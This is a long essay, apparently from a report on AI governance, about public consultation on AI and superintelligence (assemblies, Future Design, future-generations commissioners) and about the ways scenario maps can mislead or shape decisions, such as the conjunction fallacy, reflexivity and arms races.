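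The same laboratory ran a forum on AI agents in November 2025 with 503 people from the United States and India. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash were partners. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open if the user had to approve each final action. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms rather than guess. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) repeats these findings and calls public consultation an important step, but names no product that Meta changed as a result. Companies can use the answers in design, but the questions concerned how agents should behave, not whether to build more capable agents at all.

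In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a research model on the result and later added a suggested principle about respect for disabled people to the rules for its commercial models. The change was small, and the company decided which suggestion to adopt.

Assemblies on other subjects have had more effect when somebody committed in advance to respond. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended easing the country's near-total ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee examined the advice, the government called a referendum, and 66 per cent of voters approved the change in 2018. The assembly helped politicians find a proposal that voters might accept, and the voters gave the change its legitimacy. In France, President Macron promised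 to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "unfiltered", but he then rejected some and his government weakened others. The members met again in 2021 and rated the response poorly.

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, suggests a sensible division of work. Citizens’ assemblies are good at deciding how much risk a society should accept and at judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are too slow and lack the expertise to diagnose a technical failure. In an emergency, officials would act within limits an assembly had already set. An assembly could therefore help decide what a government may do once AI reaches a trigger on the map, while specialists judge whether AI has reached it.

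Some proposals would involve the public worldwide. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a citizens' assembly could slow dangerous AI if it represented humanity's diversity and was independent of both laboratories and governments. Connected by Data's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* sets out five designs, one of which would have citizens review AI summits and scientific reports. In July 2026, the Citizens' Track on AI campaign recommended ways to include citizens in the UN's next global dialogue on AI. Independence would help a global assembly gain trust, but it would also mean that no government had agreed to follow its advice.

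### Contests and workshops

Contests can produce new options for the future, whereas participants in surveys and assemblies mostly respond to options that someone else has prepared. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute offered prizes for descriptions of a good world in 2045. It received more than 100 entries, each with a timeline, short stories and answers to questions about how that world worked. The institute published the best and later made a podcast series about them.

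The rules required entrants to assume that AGI had existed for at least five years and that no major war or catastrophe had occurred. This made the entries easier to compare but excluded good futures in which people decide against AGI, so the results are not evidence that people want AGI.

The Foresight Institute asked the public to comment on its two AI Pathways scenarios. It posted forecasting questions on Metaculus about milestones in each scenario and offered $5,000 for the eight best commenters. One reader of the announcement pointed out practical errors in the decentralised scenario, arguing that batteries are still too expensive to store several days of electricity and that growing food indoors under artificial light wastes energy. The same reader praised the Tool AI scenario's suggestion of public funds that own shares in AI companies and pay dividends to citizens. Open comments like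 these can improve a scenario, but the people who write them for a prize or for pleasure are far from a random sample of the public.

People with no experience of policy can take part in a future workshop, a method the Austrian writer Robert Jungk developed with colleagues in the 1970s. Participants first criticise the present, then imagine a better future without worrying about what is practical, and finally work out how much of it they could achieve. A map-maker could run these workshops in many countries and collect the imagined futures before choosing drivers, while new ideas can still change the map.

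### Arguing as people from the future

Most of the people a 200-year map would affect are not yet born, so no survey can reach them. Tatsuyoshi Saijo, a Japanese economist, developed Future Design, a set of methods in which present-day people argue on behalf of future people.

It began with a laboratory game in which three players represent a generation and choose between two options. In one version, option A pays them $36 and option B pays $27, but each time a group chooses A, both payments fall by $9 for the next group. If five groups in a row choose A, they receive $36, $27, $18, $9 and nothing, a total of $90, compared with $135 if all five choose B.

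In some groups, one of the three players had to negotiate as an "imaginary future person" on behalf of later groups. More than twice as many of these groups chose to invest in the future, according to Saijo in the Intergenerational Foundation's *Designing the world with future generations in mind* (2022). RSA's *Can people be encouraged to take the needs of their distant descendants* (2021) reports two later versions in which 85 per cent of choices were for option B. In one, all three players took the role. In the other, nobody took it, but the players had to explain their decision to the next generation.

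The second result is perhaps more useful than the first. Governments may hesitate to seat imaginary people from 2160 at a treaty negotiation, but any government can publish a letter explaining its decision to the people alive then. However, players in the laboratory knew exactly how much their choice would harm the next group, and that group was real. Negotiators on AI would not know the exact effects of their choices, and they would be deciding for people who do not yet exist.

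Yahaba, a town of about 28,000 residents, tried the method on a real plan after Japan's Cabinet Office asked local governments in 2015 for visions of 2060. According to RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, two groups of five or six residents discussed the town as themselves, while two more spoke as "the people of 2060". The two kinds of group produced clearly different visions. The Japan Economic Foundation's *Future Design* reports that, six months later, members of the future groups told interviewers they could "grasp the big picture" and reconcile the interests of both generations. The town completed its plan in six months, and in 2018 its mayor declared Yahaba a "Future Design Town".

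The experiment involved at most 24 people, and people told to speak for those living in 2060 will probably say something different from neighbours who were not. Still, the experiment shows that residents can take the role seriously and that a local government can use the results. A better test would be whether Yahaba has spent its money differently since then. The strongest evidence that the method changes decisions still comes from laboratory experiments, in which players gave up real money.

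Speaking for future people is harder when mapping futures of intelligence, because those people would be different in each scenario. Someone speaking for an enhanced population in 2160 might defend enhancement, while someone from a world that banned it might defend the ban. Organisers could give each player a different scenario and ask all of them what they would resent about the choices made in the 2030s. Complaints that came up in several scenarios would deserve more attention than praise, since people tend to approve of the world they grew up in.

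### A commissioner and a declaration

A 2015 Welsh law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. It also created the post of Future Generations Commissioner, who represents future people and serves for seven years. The commissioner can advise public bodies, review their conduct and make recommendations. A body that rejects a recommendation must publish its reasons, but the commissioner can't overrule it.

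The best-known test came in 2019, when the Welsh First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected a new motorway around Newport that would have cost about £1.6 billion. A planning inspector had supported the motorway, but the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had argued that it failed the standards of the 2015 law. Drakeford gave the cost and the damage to wildlife as his reasons, so Howe may have influenced the decision without causing it. In the same year, a High Court judge ruled that parents and residents could not use the law to stop a school from closing, because the law's duties were too general and aspirational for a court to enforce.

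Other countries have created similar posts and then weakened them. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and did not replace him when his term ended in 2006. Hungary's ombudsman for future generations took office in 2008 and became a deputy to another ombudsman in 2012. Future people can't vote to protect an office that speaks for them, so it depends on the politicians it criticises.

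The United Nations adopted its Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, as an annex to the Pact for the Future. Member states promised to consider the needs of later generations and to use foresight more in planning. They took note of a proposal for a special envoy and agreed to review progress in the General Assembly's 2028–29 session. The declaration isn't legally binding, and it is hard to name a decision it has changed. Still, people making a scenario map can cite it as an official text, and they can use the review as a date by which governments will have to describe what they have done.

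### Public consent as a condition for superintelligence

In October 2025, a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute made the demand for buy-in much more specific. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from both the left and the right.

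The conditions are independent, because people could reject a superintelligence that scientists considered safe. Not every signatory emphasised both conditions. In Hardin's release, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the statement simply as a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, quote both conditions and propose a treaty to put such a prohibition into practice. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²² and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The halt could last for decades, and Scher and colleagues describe it as ending when developers can build superintelligence safely. If that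 were the only test, two governments could decide that developers had met it and end the halt without satisfying the public's condition. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

Nobody has said what level of support would be "strong", and Bryson Gillette's figures show why it matters. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the 34 per cent who wanted proof of safety might join the 16 per cent who already wanted development, giving 50 per cent. If everyone in the middle group joined as well, support would reach 66 per cent. The 30 per cent who want superintelligence never to exist would still be opposed. A simple majority might therefore be within reach in the United States, but a requirement of 70 per cent would amount to a ban unless people changed their minds.

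A usable definition would also have to specify whose consent counts. About 59 per cent of the world's people live in Asia. If 85 per cent of them approved and only 25 per cent of everyone else did, a worldwide vote would show 60 per cent in favour:

0.59 × 85 + 0.41 × 25 ≈ 60

Three-quarters of the people outside Asia would have lost. Requiring a majority in every region as well as worldwide would prevent this, though it would also let one region block the rest.

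A survey question about superintelligence should describe a real proposal, including the developer, the safeguards, who could switch the system off, and independent evaluators' estimate of the risk. If the question is only "Do you support superintelligence?", people can imagine whatever they like. Governments could ask the question twice, a year apart, to check that support lasts. They would still need a parliamentary vote or referendum to make the decision, because a survey gives nobody that authority.

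Critics can reply that no public ever voted on electricity or the internet, and that requiring consent would let whoever is best at frightening people block a technology. The first objection is weaker for a technology that might be impossible to withdraw. The second applies equally to reassurance, since AI companies could campaign for approval as hard as their opponents campaign against it. Over a billion people already use AI systems that can influence opinions in conversation, so a consent process would need rules on what those systems may tell voters about it.

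### Unstable opinions, rich countries and binding the unborn

Views about AI can change quickly. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less positive about it after two years of improving attitudes, with the largest shift among young adults. Members of the Swiss assembly became more positive within two weeks. If people's opinions about technology they already use are this unstable, their opinions about 2150 may mean very little.

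Opinion on the pace of AI has been steadier. Support for a pause was about 60 per cent in YouGov's 2023 poll and 67 per cent in Verasight's 2025 poll, and the share who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in February and September 2026. The questions differ, so this is only rough evidence, but it suggests asking the public about the next step and leaving long-term goals open. People can also reasonably change their minds after hearing evidence, so map-makers should record both their first and later answers, and repeat the exercise as the technology changes.

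The bias towards rich countries is harder to excuse. Almost all the evidence above comes from the United States and Switzerland. In a sample of 1,000 people that matched the world's population, about 180 would live in India, 170 in China and only 40 in the United States. The Global Assembly came close to this in 2021, when it used a lottery of places weighted by population to choose 100 people to discuss climate change. It provided interpreters and internet access, and presented its declaration at that year's UN climate conference, which had no duty to respond. In a similar assembly on AI, people who live under censorship would also need to be able to disagree with their governments safely, which an organiser can't guarantee.

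The last objection is that present majorities may bind future people, who can't object. Thomas Jefferson raised it in 1789, when he wrote that the earth belongs to the living and suggested that every law should expire after 19 years. This rule would give later generations about ten chances to reconsider over the 200 years the map covers. It would suit a treaty that limits AI research, because a later generation could let the treaty lapse and build what earlier generations had refused to.

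People in 2060 could not vote to undo a superintelligence that nobody can switch off. Refusing permission to build superintelligence also harms people who can't be consulted, such as those who will die of diseases it might have cured. But a refusal can expire, which is a reason to require a larger majority for permanent permission than for a temporary ban.

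## How scenario maps mislead, and whether they improve judgement

Researchers have seldom checked whether making a scenario map improves anyone's judgement, although officials and citizens may give up several days to help make one and governments may act on the result. Frith and Tapinos (2020) found that most writing on scenario planning explains how to do it and asserts that it works, but rarely offers evidence that a particular step leads to a particular result. A European Environment Agency review of 52 studies also found little research on how scenarios influence policy.

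### What the experiments measured

Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher, published some of the first experiments on scenarios in 1993. MBA students estimated figures such as a company's profit margin or market share, and gave a range they expected to contain the true figure. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges, which is usually an improvement because most people's ranges are too narrow. But in 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek found that psychology students who used scenarios became more confident in their 50-year forecasts on subjects such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago.

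*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) suggests two explanations for the difference. Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group and Schoemaker did not, and the MBA students knew more about their topics. Kuhn and Sniezek's 1996 result is more worrying for a long-range map, because their study was better designed and concerned forecasts over half a century.

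Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same options as losses instead of gains. Scenario planning reduced the bias and improved decisions more than traditional planning tools did. But the students rated the quality of their own decisions, so the improvement in decisions may show only that they were more satisfied with them. Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, measured behaviour instead, using a laboratory game in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Analysing several scenarios helped players drop a strategy that had stopped working, though how much it helped depended on their earlier performance.

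Phadnis and colleagues studied experts who were advising on real decisions. At three workshops, American transport agencies asked company executives, government planners and others to judge possible investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The experts answered a questionnaire a few days before each workshop. There, they spent the morning on one scenario, heard how the same investments would fare in the other scenarios, and then answered the questionnaire again.

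The experts' average confidence hardly changed. At the second workshop it went from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent, even though they changed more than two-thirds of their judgements. The direction of the changes depended on which scenario an expert had worked on. When experts changed their minds about an investment that suited their scenario, 63 per cent of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47 per cent for all investments. Experts changed only about 36 per cent of the judgements they had been most certain of, but about three-quarters of the rest. At the third workshop, 27 experts chose between more and less flexible ways to invest. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65 to 50 per cent.

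These workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice, so their effect can't be separated from the changes people make whenever they fill in a questionnaire twice. The experts' own votes also determined which investments suited a scenario, so that result is partly circular. The shift towards flexibility is encouraging for anyone who favours adaptive plans, but Phadnis and colleagues measured opinions over less than a week, and nobody can say whether the shift was right until much of the 30 years has passed.

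None of these experiments tested whether decisions turned out better 20 years later. One field study linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but successful companies may be more likely to pay for it. Reviews don't provide this evidence either. *Scenario planning for climate adaptation and management* (Oriol, Jorns and colleagues) brought together four systematic reviews and still found problems with how projects monitor and evaluate their results. A government could cheaply run a better test by giving scenarios to half of a group of forecasting teams, giving the other half the same facts and amount of time, and comparing their accuracy after five years.

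### Why detail is persuasive

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the average estimates were 0.14 per cent for the first and 0.47 per cent for the second. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion made the break in relations easier to imagine by giving forecasters a reason for it.

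Readers of scenarios can make the same mistake. If they find each step of a story believable, they may well believe the whole story, even though ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the steps before it, have only an 11 per cent chance of all happening.

Schoemaker thinks scenario planning works partly by using this bias to counter overconfidence. But the two biases cancel out only when the scenario is about something the reader had underestimated. Suppose a minister puts the chance of an AI accident at 2 per cent when it should be 10. A vivid scenario that raises the estimate to 12 per cent makes it more accurate. An equally vivid scenario about a different accident, however, could raise the minister's estimate from 0.1 per cent, which was correct, to 10.

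The usual remedy is to publish a probability for each step and multiply them. This exposes the fallacy, but small changes in the inputs can greatly change the result. Ten steps at 90 per cent each give 35 per cent, while ten at 95 per cent give 60 per cent. Critics can also make a story look less likely than it is by splitting it into more steps and underestimating the probability of each. An ending can also be likely even when every story leading to it is unlikely. If five mutually exclusive stories each have an 11 per cent chance, and all end with one power in control of advanced AI, those stories alone give that ending a 55 per cent chance. Map-makers should therefore publish separate probabilities for stories and endings.

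### Narrow sets and comfortable choices

People also tend to treat the possibilities in front of them as the full range. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes an experiment in which hospitality managers judged the likely causes of a problem from a list of 12, plus "all other". When researchers removed six of the causes from the list, the probability of those six should have moved to "all other", but very little of it did. It also describes a manufacturer whose staff expected to sell between 23 and 35 units a day. The company built a highly automated factory for that range and suffered enormous losses when a recession pushed sales well below it.

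Adding a scenario called "something else" to a map is a weak remedy, because readers will probably give it too little weight. It would be better to ask outsiders which futures they consider important before they see the map, and then compare their lists with it. Even a narrow set of scenarios may be an improvement, though, since Lang and Ramírez (2024) observe in *How Ghost Scenarios Haunt Strategy Execution* that business leaders tend to work with a single view of the future that they have never made explicit.

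Planners have long warned that readers given three scenarios will choose the middle one and treat it as a forecast. The middle scenario may be the least likely of the three, even though it looks moderate. If half of all forecasters expect superintelligence by 2032 and the other half expect it never to arrive, a middle scenario that puts it in 2070 matches nobody's view. An even number of scenarios removes the middle, though readers can still choose whichever suits them. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 24 large Australian companies that reported on climate scenarios. The temperatures, data and assumptions they used varied so much that companies could pick favourable futures. Only some companies showed that the scenarios had changed their investments or business.

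Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for harder scenarios, because the resulting tools often work in easier ones too. This is good advice for tools like emergency communications, but not for a policy like a permanent ban on advanced AI, which works well only in a dangerous future.

Uncomfortable scenarios also have to reach the people who would dislike them. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, managers at an American transport company had lively discussions about the future of electric trucks but were reluctant to present their scenarios to top executives because the ideas felt too speculative.

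Chermack and colleagues describe a similar problem at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston. In 2005 its new director asked for a 20-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that took account of the growing abilities of private companies and other countries. Many leaders considered commercial human spaceflight unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, in which the centre kept its traditional role. A private company, SpaceX, has carried NASA astronauts into orbit since 2020. Chermack and colleagues, who include a NASA insider, credit the rejected scenarios with encouraging later partnerships with industry, though an insider may overrate that influence. Even so, leaders can evidently return to an idea they have rejected.

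Even people who accept an uncomfortable scenario may not change their forecasts. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues note that people seldom look for evidence against a favoured view unless prompted, and that listing reasons against it affects their confidence more than listing reasons for it. But in their own experiments, people who imagined a task going badly did not predict finishing it any later. Leaders who read a bleak scenario should therefore also have to explain what in their present plan would fail if it came true.

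### Scenarios that change what they describe

Unlike a weather forecast, a scenario about people can change what it describes. Researchers call this reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips. The industry used it as a baseline for planning, and companies that feared falling behind worked to keep up with it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

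Sarma and colleagues expect AI forecasts to have similar effects. Optimistic ones attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may discourage investment or make people complacent. Forecasters and AI laboratories also share social networks and incentives, so they can make the same mistakes at the same time. Forecasts may also have effects the forecaster doesn't want. Jedlička points out that Marx's analysis of class conflict inspired movements that tried to bring about what he predicted, but gave his opponents something to organise against.

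Scenarios can help cause the events they describe, and scenarios about an AI race are the most serious case. Suppose two governments would prefer not to race, but each will start if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that the other is racing. Each puts the chance at 30 per cent. A persuasive scenario raises both estimates to 45 per cent, and both governments start racing. The scenario then looks accurate, although it caused the race.

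Something like this happened in the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States expanded its missile forces, and in 1961 satellite photographs helped show that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. By 1970 it had more than 1,000. The American expansion was probably one reason, though the Soviet Union had others, including its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis.

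Warnings can also prevent what they describe. In 1983 the television film *The Day After* showed an American town before and after a nuclear war. President Reagan wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed", and four years later he signed a treaty that abolished a class of nuclear missiles. The film was at most a small part of the reason, but it suggests a difference between telling people that they are losing a race they can still win, as talk of the missile gap did, and showing them a war that nobody wins.

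In the race ending of *AI 2027*, AI kills nearly everyone, but readers first follow a long and detailed contest between the United States and China. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said in May 2025 that he had read it. When his interviewer asked about pausing AI development, he worried that China would not pause too. He may have held that view before reading it, but authors evidently can't control which lesson a leader takes from a scenario.

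Map-makers could reduce the danger by showing, for each race, how both sides could leave it and what each would need to see the other do first. They could also publish conditional probabilities, such as a 40 per cent chance of a race without inspections and 10 per cent with them. If governments then agreed to inspections and no race followed, people could judge the forecast by the 10 per cent figure instead of dismissing the 40 per cent figure as a false alarm. A government could still read only the branch in which its rival cheats.

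### Who decides what is thinkable

*There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which managers, executives and postgraduates received realistic but biased views of the business world. These views could dramatically change the scenarios they then built. Whoever writes the briefing papers for a workshop can therefore influence which scenarios people discuss, even if the participants write every scenario themselves. This could affect policy, since the transport experts' advice shifted towards whatever suited the scenario in front of them.

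*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts about the future of AI. One is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Another is a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The third is from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm that AI does to marginalised communities.

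| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | AI disempowers or kills everyone | Fear and regulation cause stagnation | AI entrenches existing inequality |
| Better future | Humanity survives | Markets and technology bring abundance | Communities shape technology and can refuse it |
| Who should act | Governments, together | Entrepreneurs | The people affected |

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three treat the future as almost fixed unless people adopt the author's own solution, and that this narrows the choices governments consider. They see similar thinking in American policy, where a 2025 executive order on AI leadership presents AI development as a strategic race and regulation as an obstacle.

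The charge of determinism is partly unfair, because someone who says disaster will follow unless governments act believes action matters. Oldenburg and Papyshev also compared only one text from each source, and they acknowledge they can't show how such ideas reach policymakers. Their comparison is more persuasive about what each author leaves out. A map based on MIRI's text would branch on whether governments stop superintelligence, and one based on Andreessen's would branch on whether they leave entrepreneurs alone. Neither would have an obvious place for a future in which AI is safe and profitable but the people whose data and work helped build it are worse off because of it.

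Outside critics are the standard remedy. Sarma and colleagues want more of them from other fields, such as history and cognitive science, and value structured disagreement over consensus. Critics would have to establish whether they disagree about facts, about how the world works, or about values. Outside criticism can improve a map. For example, reviewers of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios got a second ending added to the arms race scenario. But such criticism is too rare. Sarma and colleagues find that single teams or individuals produced most of the influential AI forecasting models, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce their results. Critics would have more influence if they could add a scenario under their own names, because mapmakers can ignore a comment.

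### One map or several?

Faggella wants nations to share one map. If that map guided research funding, scientists who expected a different future would struggle to fund work that might prove them right. The map could also lead countries to adopt the same rules, for example on brain implants, which would end useful comparisons between them. If every country banned the implants, a mistaken ban could last for decades.

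Using several maps would reduce the risk of overlooking an important future. If each of three independent maps has a 40 per cent chance of missing a given important future, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4³, or about 6 per cent. If the same small circle of people writes and reviews all three, that chance could be close to 40 per cent. Rival maps therefore need different authors, funders and starting assumptions.

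Having several competing maps can still make matters worse. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, most of them known for hawkish views, write a rival assessment of Soviet strategy. The panel, known as Team B, greatly overestimated some Soviet weapons programmes, but its conclusions were useful to politicians who wanted higher military spending. With several maps available, leaders can pick the one that supports what they already planned to do. Governments also need some common ground to negotiate a treaty, and they won't have it if each map defines superintelligence differently.

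A reasonable compromise is for teams to share definitions and questions but write their own scenarios. Each year, every team could estimate the probabilities of the same 50 events happening by set dates, such as a named group of countries allowing inspections of data centres. An independent body would publish each team's accuracy. Governments could still negotiate in common terms, and they would find it harder to justify relying on a map from a team that was often wrong.

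Error records work best when people get answers quickly. In the 1970s Shell worried that its young geologists were too confident about where they would find oil. It gave them past cases, asked how likely each was to have oil, and then told them what drilling had found. Their estimates became much more accurate. Mapping teams could learn the same way from questions about the next year or two. Their records would help governments identify careless teams, but not choose between two careful ones that disagree about 2100. Where that disagreement affects a decision, governments should test their policies against both maps.
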